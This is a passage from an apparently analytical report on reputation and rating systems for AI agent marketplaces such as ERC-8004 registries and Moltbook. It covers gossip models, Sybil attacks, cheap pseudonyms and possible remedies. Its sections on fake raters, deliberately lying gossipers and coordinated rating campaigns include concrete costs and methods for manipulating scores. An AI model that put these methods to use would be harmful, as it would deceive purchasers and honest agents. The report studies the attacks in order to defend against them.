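1. The client opens a job that names the contractor, an expiry date and, if the client wants one, an evaluator.
2. The client's payment goes into a shared escrow contract.
3. The contractor does the work, and the evaluator may check it.
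4. The escrow pays the contractor if the job succeeds, and refunds the client if the job fails or expires.

The marketplace records the parties and the outcome, much like an observation in the model. The recorded outcome is coarse, however, because careful work and barely acceptable work both end in payment.

This record is hard to combine with ERC-8004 ratings. Xiong and colleagues found no overlap between the addresses where contractors receive ACP payments and those they declare in the identity registry. Of the 669 ratings on Base that cite an x402 payment, 668 lead to the ACP escrow, but the payment data don't show which registered agent did the work. A contractor could therefore have many refunded jobs on ACP and an excellent rating in the registry, and a purchaser couldn't connect the two.

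### What Moltbook reveals about contact between agents

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. Activity was very unequal, as in human communities, and attention to posts faded with time.

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) maps which agents reply to each other on Moltbook. Agents replied to a mean of 11.7 others but a median of only 1, because a few very active agents replied to many others. Incoming replies were spread more evenly, with agents receiving replies from a median of 6 others and the same mean. Well-connected agents tended to interact with poorly connected ones. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found the same tendency and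 concluded that unequal activity alone couldn't explain the network's structure.

Only 19.7 per cent of reply links ran in both directions, compared with 30 to 70 per cent in some human networks. The news article *AI代理2026社交網絡* (張, 2026) gives a reciprocity of 3.8 per cent and attributes 31 per cent of posts to 136 accounts, but it cites no study and gives no sample or method for either figure. It also dates Moltbook's launch to June 2026, although researchers had published data from the site in February. The 19.7 per cent figure is more reliable because its definition is known.

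If agents in markets also rarely deal with each other in both directions, they have little opportunity for direct reciprocity and need reputations more. But a reply on Moltbook takes almost no effort and may not benefit the other agent, so it isn't a donation. Upvotes rate posts, not how agents treat their partners. The studies also don't identify replies in which one agent passes on an opinion of another, so Moltbook provides evidence about contact between agents but not about gossip.

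### Equal chance of contact

Neither Moltbook nor the payment data fits the assumption of a well-mixed population. ASPERN's *rating changes*, a page from a data vendor, gives counts from about 1 December 2026. On Olas, another marketplace, 158 suppliers served requests that produced 3.6 million payment events, or about 22,500 per supplier. Just 1,413 addresses made 64 per cent of the payments that ASPERN tracks. Of the 97,593 addresses that had ever paid, 62,943 had done so only once.

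These figures fit a market with a few busy suppliers, a small core of frequent purchasers and many one-time visitors. Agreement should be much easier to reach about the busy suppliers than about everybody, since many purchasers have dealt with them directly. One-time visitors have little reason to protect their own reputations, but they could benefit from other purchasers' ratings of the suppliers.

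On Moltbook, the most active agents reach others mainly by replying to them. If agents shared ratings the same way, well-connected agents would push their opinions onto others instead of waiting to be asked. In the network models, pushing opinions this way slows agreement.

### Enough repeated observation

Most agents in the registries have no rating, and most rated agents have only one reviewer, whereas in the model every agent re-rates every other agent in each cycle. OB-David, in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, examined Ethereum up to 9 June 2026 and found that 95 per cent of registered agents had no clients in the feedback data. Of the 1,652 agents with clients, 89 per cent had exactly one.

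ASPERN's later counts, which cover more chains, are similar. Of 236,802 rated agents, 217,859 (92 per cent) had one rater. In October, ASPERN had counted 93,000 rated agents, of which 81 per cent had one rater, so nearly all of the growth since then came from agents with a single rater. The comparison is only approximate, because some of the vendor's all-time totals fell over the same period and it may have changed its definitions or coverage.

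The conditional agreement, h_G, compares different raters' opinions of the same agent, so it could be measured for at most the 18,943 agents with two or more raters, or 0.8 per cent of the 2.36 million registrations that ASPERN counts. These agents are probably more popular than the rest, so their h_G might not be typical. The sample would still be large enough for a first estimate if the raters used the same scale and judged the same kind of work.

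A rating also doesn't prove that its author observed anything. Xiong and colleagues checked whether reviewers on Base had ever sent anyone the kind of payment that x402 uses. Only 6.2 per cent had, and they wrote 5.1 per cent of the ratings. Some of the others may have checked whether a service was online, which doesn't require a purchase, but such checks don't show how carefully a contractor works. Many ratings also come from accounts that appear to be under common control.

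### Gossip open to all

Public registries come closest to the model in this respect, since anyone can read them and almost anyone can write to them. The median cost of writing a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base. Even 0.27 cents could discourage ratings of jobs that cost only a cent or two, because the reviewer pays all of it and others get the benefit.

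Confidentiality is a greater obstacle. Each rating publicly links the client's address to the contractor, so a firm that rates its suppliers could reveal them to competitors. The firm could protect its privacy by using a new address for each rating, but its ratings would then have less influence in Quicknode's explorer, which gives less weight to wallets with little history. In the discussion of OB-David's results, one participant suggested that agents could instead prove that a deal took place without revealing its contents. Such proofs might suit a group of firms that want to share ratings without publishing their contracts.

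Dealings on closed platforms don't appear in the registries. A platform could show every member the same ratings and so produce complete agreement, but members would have to trust the operator not to delete or invent any. Its ratings would also be useless to agents elsewhere. The registry studies can't show how many ratings such platforms hold or whether agents also exchange opinions in private messages. Some commenters on OB-David's study argued that the sparse public network may be only a small part of a richer one.

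### One norm of judgement

Agents that use ERC-8004 don't rate the same qualities or apply the same norm. On BNB Smart Chain, many ratings concern personality, while those on Base often concern the risk of dealing with a contract or counterparty. Some tags also have identical ratings for every agent. On Base, all 2,946 ratings tagged "trade" were 0 and all 957 tagged "miner-vouch" were 1, so agreement within each tag was perfect but gave no information about who deserves help.

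There are good reasons to rate different tasks separately. Quicknode gives the example of a coding agent that scores 90 for quality and 40 for cost. Purchasers who care about different scores could differ in their overall opinions of the agent without either being wrong. A designer who looked only at those overall opinions would underestimate how far purchasers agree about each attribute. But separate ratings also divide the evidence, and rated agents on Ethereum had two ratings on average, which is too few to spread over several tasks.

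Observers would need to know the client's standing to apply Stern Judging to a contractor's poor work, and the records rarely show it. An ERC-8004 record includes the client's address, but a client needn't be a registered agent and may have no ratings of its own. OB-David found that ordinary wallets wrote most of the ratings on Ethereum and that ratings between agents were rare. Agents can use ordinary wallets too, so ratings between agents could be more common than they appear. Still, ASPERN could link only 916 of its 97,593 paying addresses to a known agent.

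Readers usually have to judge a contractor by the rating alone, so these ratings have the same weakness as image scoring. A contractor that worked less carefully for a notorious client could add a response explaining why, but this would help only if other agents read it and took it into account. Simple ratings may still be enough for a purchaser that only wants to avoid careless contractors.

Outright refusals are even harder to judge because they produce no payment and no finished task. Xiong and colleagues recommend that each rating refer to a verifiable interaction, such as a completed payment. This would make the remaining ratings more reliable but exclude most refusals, so the registry would need another way to record refusals for agents to apply Stern Judging.

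### Behaviour that changes more slowly than reputation

An old rating is useful only if the agent still behaves as it did when it was rated. *ERC-8004* doesn't require agents to state which model they run, so an operator can replace the model and keep the ratings. The operator can also sell the agent's identity with its ratings attached. A participant in the standard's forum discussion objected that an agent isn't guaranteed to produce the same outcome after somebody buys or trades it.

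The registry's average gives old and new ratings equal weight, so a decline in quality shows up more slowly for agents that already have many ratings. The most-rated agent in Xiong and colleagues' data had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. If its quality dropped and every new client gave it 50, it would take 385 new ratings to bring the average below 90. For an agent with four ratings of 100, two would be enough.

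Clients could revoke ratings that no longer apply, but this seems to be rare. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) contains 980 ratings from 197 addresses and no revocations. Quicknode's explorer lowers an agent's reliability score if clients revoke many of its ratings. Clients that withdraw old complaints after an agent has fixed a fault could therefore lower one part of the agent's score while raising another.

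In *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, Chard (2026) presents Cairn, a platform where agents look up other agents' opinions of a service before using it and submit a rating with evidence afterwards. Ratings count for less as they age, and scores based on little evidence stay closer to a default. If a rating lost half its weight every 30 days, it would have 1/64 of its original weight after 180 days. Discounting old ratings this way would expose a decline in performance sooner, but it would also discard valid information about agents that hadn't changed. Attaching each rating to a model version and discounting it only when the version changes would be more precise.

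Many agents might change at the same time. Xiong and colleagues found the same description of a trading agent in the files of 49,187 agents, almost all on BNB Smart Chain. If these agents share software, a single update could change how more than half the agents on that chain behave before anybody had rated the new version. The registries don't record enough to show how often such updates happen.

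### Does a registry act as a single source?

A registry acts as a single source only if agents look up its ratings, all get the same answer and adopt it. For cooperation to be stable at b/c = 5, they would need to do this for about a third of the agents they rate.

Public data don't show how often agents look up ratings (Q, the probability of consulting the source), because reading a score from outside the blockchain requires no transaction and leaves no record there. It is also unclear whether ratings influence agents' decisions. OB-David found that more active agents had better reputations, but thought this was probably because they had more opportunities to receive ratings. Xiong and colleagues didn't test whether scores affect what happens to agents afterwards.

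An agent that consulted one chain's registry would learn almost nothing about the scores in another. Xiong and colleagues compared average scores for agents that declared registrations on two chains and had ratings on both. The correlation was 0.05 for 159 agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base, and 0.14 for 28 agents on Ethereum and Base. Neither differs significantly from zero. This doesn't prove that reviewers disagreed about the same conduct, because what gets rated differs between chains and nearly all of the 159 agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain.

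Cooperation requires more consultation when registries are separate. If agents pick one of three independent registries at random for each rating they look up, Q must be at least 0.58 instead of 0.33. With nine or more independent registries or scoring services, even constant consultation would not be enough.

ERC-8004 has no built-in way to prove that identities on different chains belong to the same agent, but some projects are trying to join the separate records. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, for example, proposes signed links between identities, with penalties that remain even if an agent removes a link. Xiong and colleagues advise making each registry reliable first, because sharing ratings would otherwise spread manipulation from the weakest chain to the others.

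As deployed, ERC-8004 is a shared archive of ratings from which each reader builds its own source. A marketplace could turn it into a single source by applying one formula to ratings from one set of reviewers and showing every purchaser the resulting score before they hire. The marketplace could then estimate Q from its own logs. To find out whether purchasers act on the scores, it could hide them from a random share of purchasers and compare which agents the two groups hire.

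## Theory and measurement: false identities and dishonest ratings

The formula for the critical gossip duration, τ*, assumes that every agent keeps one identity and passes on its ratings truthfully. Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011) name three threats that these assumptions rule out: agents with a bad reputation can start again under a new name, raters can be careless or dishonest, and fake accounts can supply phantom feedback. More gossip does not remove any of these threats and can give fake accounts more influence.

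### When a bad name costs nothing to drop

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) analyse a population whose members meet at random and play the prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs are those of a donation game played in both directions at once, with a b/c of 2. Everybody can look up the full history of every name, so nobody disagrees about the record. In each period, newcomers replace a share α of the players. Players can take a new name for free, and nobody can tell a renamed player from a real newcomer.

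Players with permanent names can sustain full cooperation by defecting only against those who broke the rules in the previous period. If players can change names freely, a player can defect, take a new name and be welcomed as a newcomer. Players could still deter this by all refusing to cooperate after anyone defects, but then a single mistake or malicious player would end cooperation permanently.

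A more robust solution is to impose dues on newcomers, who must cooperate with established players even though those players sometimes defect against them. A player that changes its name owes the dues again, so it gains nothing by defecting and then renaming itself. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium achieves substantially more cooperation than this one. Established players must earn enough more than newcomers to make renaming unprofitable. Letting them exploit newcomers creates that gap with the least total loss, because part of what a newcomer loses goes to the established player.

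The dues reduce the average payoff by a fraction α/(2 − α). That is 0.5 per cent if players stay for 100 periods on average, 5 per cent if they stay for 10, and 14 per cent if they stay for 4. The loss could be greater in markets like those ASPERN tracks, where almost two-thirds of paying addresses had paid only once.

The gossip model sets a similar limit on how far agents can trust newcomers. At b/c = 5, with errors of 2 per cent and complete agreement, a discriminator earns 3.77 from one turn as donor and one as recipient. An agent that never helps and takes a new name after each refusal earns 4.9 times the chance that a newcomer is in good standing. It does better than the discriminators if this chance exceeds 77 per cent. At b/c = 1.5, the limit is 32 per cent. More gossip can't raise these limits, because a new name has no history to gossip about.

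The gain from a refusal is always c in the donation game, but in a market it may grow with the agent's reputation. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models agents whose good reputation attracts more business, which also gives them more to steal. Suppose a contractor earns $10 a week. If it changed its name, its earnings would fall to zero and take eight weeks to recover at a steady rate, costing it about $40. If it holds $100 in prepaid orders, it gains by keeping the money and changing its name.

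### How fake raters shift a score

Suppose Charlie has 20 ratings of 60 out of 100, and purchasers hire only contractors that average at least 90. With n ratings that average m, the number of top ratings he needs to reach a target t is

k = n(t − m)/(100 − t)

or 20 × 30/10 = 60. At the median cost of a rating that Xiong and colleagues measured, 60 fake ratings would cost him 16 cents on Base and $3.30 on Ethereum. Damaging a competitor is cheaper: ten ratings of zero would pull a contractor with 20 ratings of 90 down to an average of 60. If the registry doesn't limit the values, as in ERC-8004, Charlie needs only one rating of 690.

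Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the mean with a median or trimmed mean, so that one extreme value can't decide the score. But a median doesn't stop an attacker with many accounts. Charlie could raise his median to 100 with 21 fake ratings, about a third as many as he would need to raise a capped mean to 90.

The main theoretical result explains why a better formula is not enough. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings, and not on which accounts occupy which positions in the pattern. Traupman notes that fake accounts can in theory defeat any symmetric system. An attacker can build a copy of the entire network out of fake accounts, and a symmetric score can't distinguish the copy from the original. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, credit Cheng and Friedman (2005) with this result. ("Sybil" is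 the usual name for a fake identity.)

Scores can resist such copies if they start from agents the reader already trusts. One method, maximum flow, treats past work as pipes and measures how much trust can flow from the reader to the agent being scored. If Bob has done ten hours of work for Alice, no fake account that depends on Bob's word can get a score above 10 from her, however much work Bob claims it did for him.

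However, Stannat and colleagues point out that the total can still grow without limit. Bob could create 100 fake accounts that each score 10. If Alice helps every agent with that score, he receives 100 favours for the same ten hours of work. Seuken and Parkes had seemed to prove that any system with three reasonable properties must allow this kind of gain. Stannat and colleagues find that the proof left out the real work an attacker does to get started. The result fails once they count that work, although they derive new impossibility results from other properties.

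Other systems limit what an attacker's accounts can achieve together. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) caps the number of bogus votes at the number of trust links between attackers and honest users. *AgentValve* (2026) applies a similar limit to payments between AI agents, so creating more fake identities doesn't increase the total credit honest agents extend to the attacker.

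These defences conflict with the need for agreement. If Alice and Dana each start from agents they trust, they may reach different scores for Charlie, and under Stern Judging an honest agent can lose its good reputation as a result. They would agree if everybody started from the same trusted agents, but somebody would have to choose those agents, and corrupting them would corrupt every score. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) examines a related trade-off between resisting fake accounts, working without trusted parties and suiting many kinds of application.

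### How fake accounts can raise agreement

Random copying is particularly vulnerable, because fake accounts can repeat the same rating forever while honest agents keep adopting what they hear. Suppose that F fake accounts join a much larger population of N honest agents. If agents copy one at a time, each of them copies about τN/2 opinions about every other agent, and each copied opinion comes directly from a fake with a probability of about F/N. By the end of the gossip, the share of honest agents whose rating originated with a fake is about

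1 − e^(−Fτ/2)

The size of the population cancels out, because agents in larger populations copy more often. (If all agents copy at once, they need twice as many copies to reach the same agreement, so half as many fakes have the same effect.)

| Fake accounts | Share of ratings from fakes at τ = 0.118 | At τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 39% |
| 5 | 26% | 92% |
| 10 | 45% | 99% |
| 20 | 69% | almost 100% |

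At b/c = 5, twenty fake accounts are therefore enough to supply most opinions at the critical gossip duration, even among a million honest agents. Longer gossip would make an honest market more productive, but it also gives the attacker nearly complete control.

Suppose honest agents are evenly split about a careless contractor, so two of them agree half the time. Honest gossip at τ = 0.118 would raise agreement to 56 per cent. If twenty fake accounts praise the contractor, about 85 per cent of honest agents end up rating it good, and agreement rises to at least 74 per cent. The conditional agreement h_G for this contractor is about 0.85, well above the 0.61 that Stern Judging requires. A designer who checked only h_G would conclude that the attack had improved the market.

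A single source drawn at random is safer when only a few agents are fake. With ten fakes among 10,000 agents, a fake would be the source in only 0.1 per cent of cycles. But this protection disappears if an attacker can create thousands of accounts for free.

### Manipulation in the ERC-8004 registries

Xiong and colleagues treated reviewers as coordinated if the same account first funded their wallets, directly or through a chain of other wallets.

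| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median effect on scores of agents with both kinds of rating | +11.0 | −9.1 | −0.2 |

A shared funder doesn't prove common control, because an exchange or platform could fund the wallets of many unrelated customers. Some flagged reviewers may therefore be independent. The method also misses attackers who use a separate funder for each account. But the way these groups behave supports the suspicion of common control. Some work through long lists of agents and give them the same scores and tags, which Xiong and colleagues consider more typical of automated rating than of independent reviews. On Base, one reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times.

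The last row shows clear inflation only on Ethereum. On BNB Smart Chain, flagged reviewers gave lower scores than other reviewers, perhaps because their programs used a standard score in the 70s. Manipulators may therefore be trying to make agents look active as well as good.

Most agents' ratings would be easy to inflate. Among agents with ratings on a 100-point scale, the median agent needed one more rating of 100 to reach an average of 90, and between 68 and 88 per cent needed five or fewer, depending on the chain. On Base, the median attack cost 0.27 cents. Agents there with traceable payments had received a median of 70 cents, about 259 times as much.

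The flagged ratings also make it harder to estimate h_G from the registries. If they were spread evenly across agents on Base, both ratings would be flagged in about 86 per cent of random pairs. The two ratings in such a pair could agree closely just because the same program produced both.

### When lying pays

Even agents with a single identity may have reasons to lie. Wu, Számadó and colleagues (2021), in *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies*, assume that a gossiper has a stake in both the listener and the target, meaning that it shares in their gains and losses. A stake can be negative, as between competitors. The listener believes what it hears, and helps the target if the gossip is good. Help costs the listener c and brings the target b, so a good report benefits the gossiper if

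(stake in target) × b > (stake in listener) × c

This condition doesn't depend on whether the report is true. An agent with a stake only in the target, such as another agent from the same operator, always praises it, and a competitor of the target always criticises it. An agent with equal positive stakes in the listener and the target tells the truth about cooperators but covers for defectors. At b/c = 5, it reports a defector honestly only if its stake in the listener is more than five times its stake in the target. A high b/c therefore reduces the amount of gossip agents need but increases the incentive to protect defectors.

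Lying differs from the noise and bias in the gossip model, which affect all ratings in the same way. Wu and colleagues add that noise stays at a fixed level, whereas a lie that benefits the liar can spread as others imitate it. Their model leaves out damage to the liar's own reputation, which could make honesty more attractive.

Listeners can protect themselves by comparing several independent reports, as long as most sources are honest. If 20 per cent of sources lie about Charlie, the majority of three reports is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the majority of five 6 per cent. But if fake accounts raise the share of liars to 60 per cent, comparing more reports makes errors more likely, with the majority of three wrong 65 per cent of the time and the majority of five 68 per cent. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, regular agents did better than two colluding liars, but they had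 the advantage of outnumbering them.

### Does the motive for gossip matter?

Testori, Hemelrijk and Beersma (2022) use a simulation to support the claim in their title, *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated*. Agents meet at random and become more or less willing to cooperate with a partner depending on what they experience and hear. Some gossipers always tell the truth. Self-serving gossipers report every previous partner as a defector. A third kind reports real defections but not cooperation, as people might when venting anger.

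Self-serving and venting gossip always reduced cooperation compared with direct experience alone. Truthful gossip increased it only if the group was inclined to cooperate from the start. Venting is particularly relevant to rating systems because every report is true but the overall picture is still misleading, which a signature or proof of payment wouldn't correct. When agents could choose their partners, however, cooperation reached 85 to 90 per cent whatever the motive for gossip.

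Experiments with people support a weaker version of the claim. Testori and colleagues describe one by Fonseca and Peters in which inaccuracies added by the experimenters reduced cooperation, while lies that participants chose to tell increased it. Most of the participants who lied exaggerated to punish defectors or help the listener. In a later experiment by the same researchers, gossipers lied twice as often when competing. Motives seem to affect how much harm a false report does, though neither experiment assigned people a motive.

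*Scarce and directly beneficial reputations support cooperation* (Samu, Számadó and Takács, 2020) tested gossip under four sets of incentives. Gossip significantly increased cooperation in only one, where participants had a limited number of reputation points to give one another and earned money for those they received. Cooperation rose from 21 to 33 per cent when gossip began, but the increase didn't last. Participants in this condition also sent more negative messages about people with high scores, which suggests that self-interest can encourage both cooperation and unfair gossip.

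In the later experiment by Samu and Takács, participants earned more if their reputation was better than those of five assigned rivals, and they spoke more negatively about these rivals. The chance to request a second report reduced this bias when little money was at stake, but not when the stakes were high. Another condition let people reply to a gossiper with a message, as a simple form of social bond. Listeners then trusted praise more, raising the target's score by more than in the control sessions, but cooperation was no higher, at 40.3 per cent compared with 41.8. In every condition, people who had cooperated more in the past received more cooperation, so reputations were still useful despite the lies.

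Bonds between raters can also suppress criticism. In eBay's early years, its founder urged users to leave negative feedback when a trade deserved it. Friedman and Resnick suggest that users were reluctant to do so because they feared negative feedback in return.

### What the remedies cost

Each of the main remedies restores a different assumption of the basic model.

| Remedy | Assumption it restores | Main cost | What an attacker can still do |
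|---|---|---|---|
| One identity per accountable owner | A bad name is permanent | Less privacy, and a certifier that everybody must trust | Lie under its own name |
| Deposits | Misconduct has lasting consequences | Locked-up money, and somebody to judge misconduct | Cheat when the gain exceeds the deposit |
| Ratings only after payment | Raters have dealt with the agent | No ratings of refusals or free services | Pay itself |
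| Weighting by the rater's record | Reports are about equally honest | Little influence for new raters | Build a good record, then lie |

An owner doesn't have to reveal its name to everybody. Friedman and Resnick propose a certifier that approves one permanent pseudonym per person in each market, using a cryptographic method called a blind signature so that it never sees the pseudonym. Players who use these pseudonyms can cooperate almost fully, and newcomers don't have to accept worse treatment at first. For AI agents, the certificate would have to belong to the operator, because one operator can run thousands of agents. An operator that sets up several companies might still obtain several certificates.

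Deposits and entry fees work without proof of identity, but it is hard to find an amount that suits everybody. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which players stay for ten periods on average, and money matters only a hundredth as much to rich players as to poor ones. A player gains 1 by defecting, so only a fee of about 100 deters the rich. Poor players can earn only about 10 in total, so that fee would keep them out. The problem would be serious on Base, where a deposit of $10 is 14 times what the median agent with traceable payments had received.

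A deposit also has to grow with the business it protects. The contractor with $100 in prepaid orders would lose $40 in earnings by cheating, so it would need a deposit of more than $60. Gatta and colleagues warn that larger deposits also make honest work more expensive, which can affect agents' effort.

Requiring a payment before each rating doesn't prove that a real deal took place, because an attacker can own both the buyer and the seller. *Anduin* points out that money paid between the attacker's own accounts isn't lost, so each fake sale costs only the transaction fee. If the marketplace charged a percentage commission, both fake and real sales would be more expensive. An independent evaluator could check the work, but *Anduin* cites a minimum of $1.00 for such services, while a typical payment is one cent.

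*Anduin* instead gives weight to payments that an attacker can't recover. To rate an unfamiliar provider, a buyer starts with the providers it already pays, finds other buyers that pay them too, and looks at where else those buyers spend money. Fake buyers count only to the extent that they have paid the buyer's existing providers. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20 per cent of what those buyers spent, compared with 0.9 per cent for a standard method that counts shared customers. The method also gave the top rank to the provider a buyer chose next for 23.6 per cent of buyers, compared with 3.7 per cent when providers were ranked by number of customers. However, it measures where buyers spend money rather than how well providers work, it can't help a buyer without a payment history, and it gives different buyers different scores.

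Weighting reports by the rater's record addresses dishonesty more directly. Participants in Samu and Takács's experiment did this unprompted, giving little weight to criticism from people with bad reputations. In *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, Christiano (2014) proposes a protocol that limits the damage each malicious user can do. But if accounts are free, an attacker can multiply that damage by creating more of them, unless new accounts start with almost no influence. That restriction also disadvantages honest newcomers, because other agents ignore their reports.

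A market would therefore need to limit the number of accounts, or make them costly, before relying on cross-checks or majority votes. Payment records could then show which raters had dealt with an agent, and planted jobs of known quality could show which of those raters were honest. When estimating h_G, the designer should compare ratings from different owners and count each owner once, no matter how many agents it runs.
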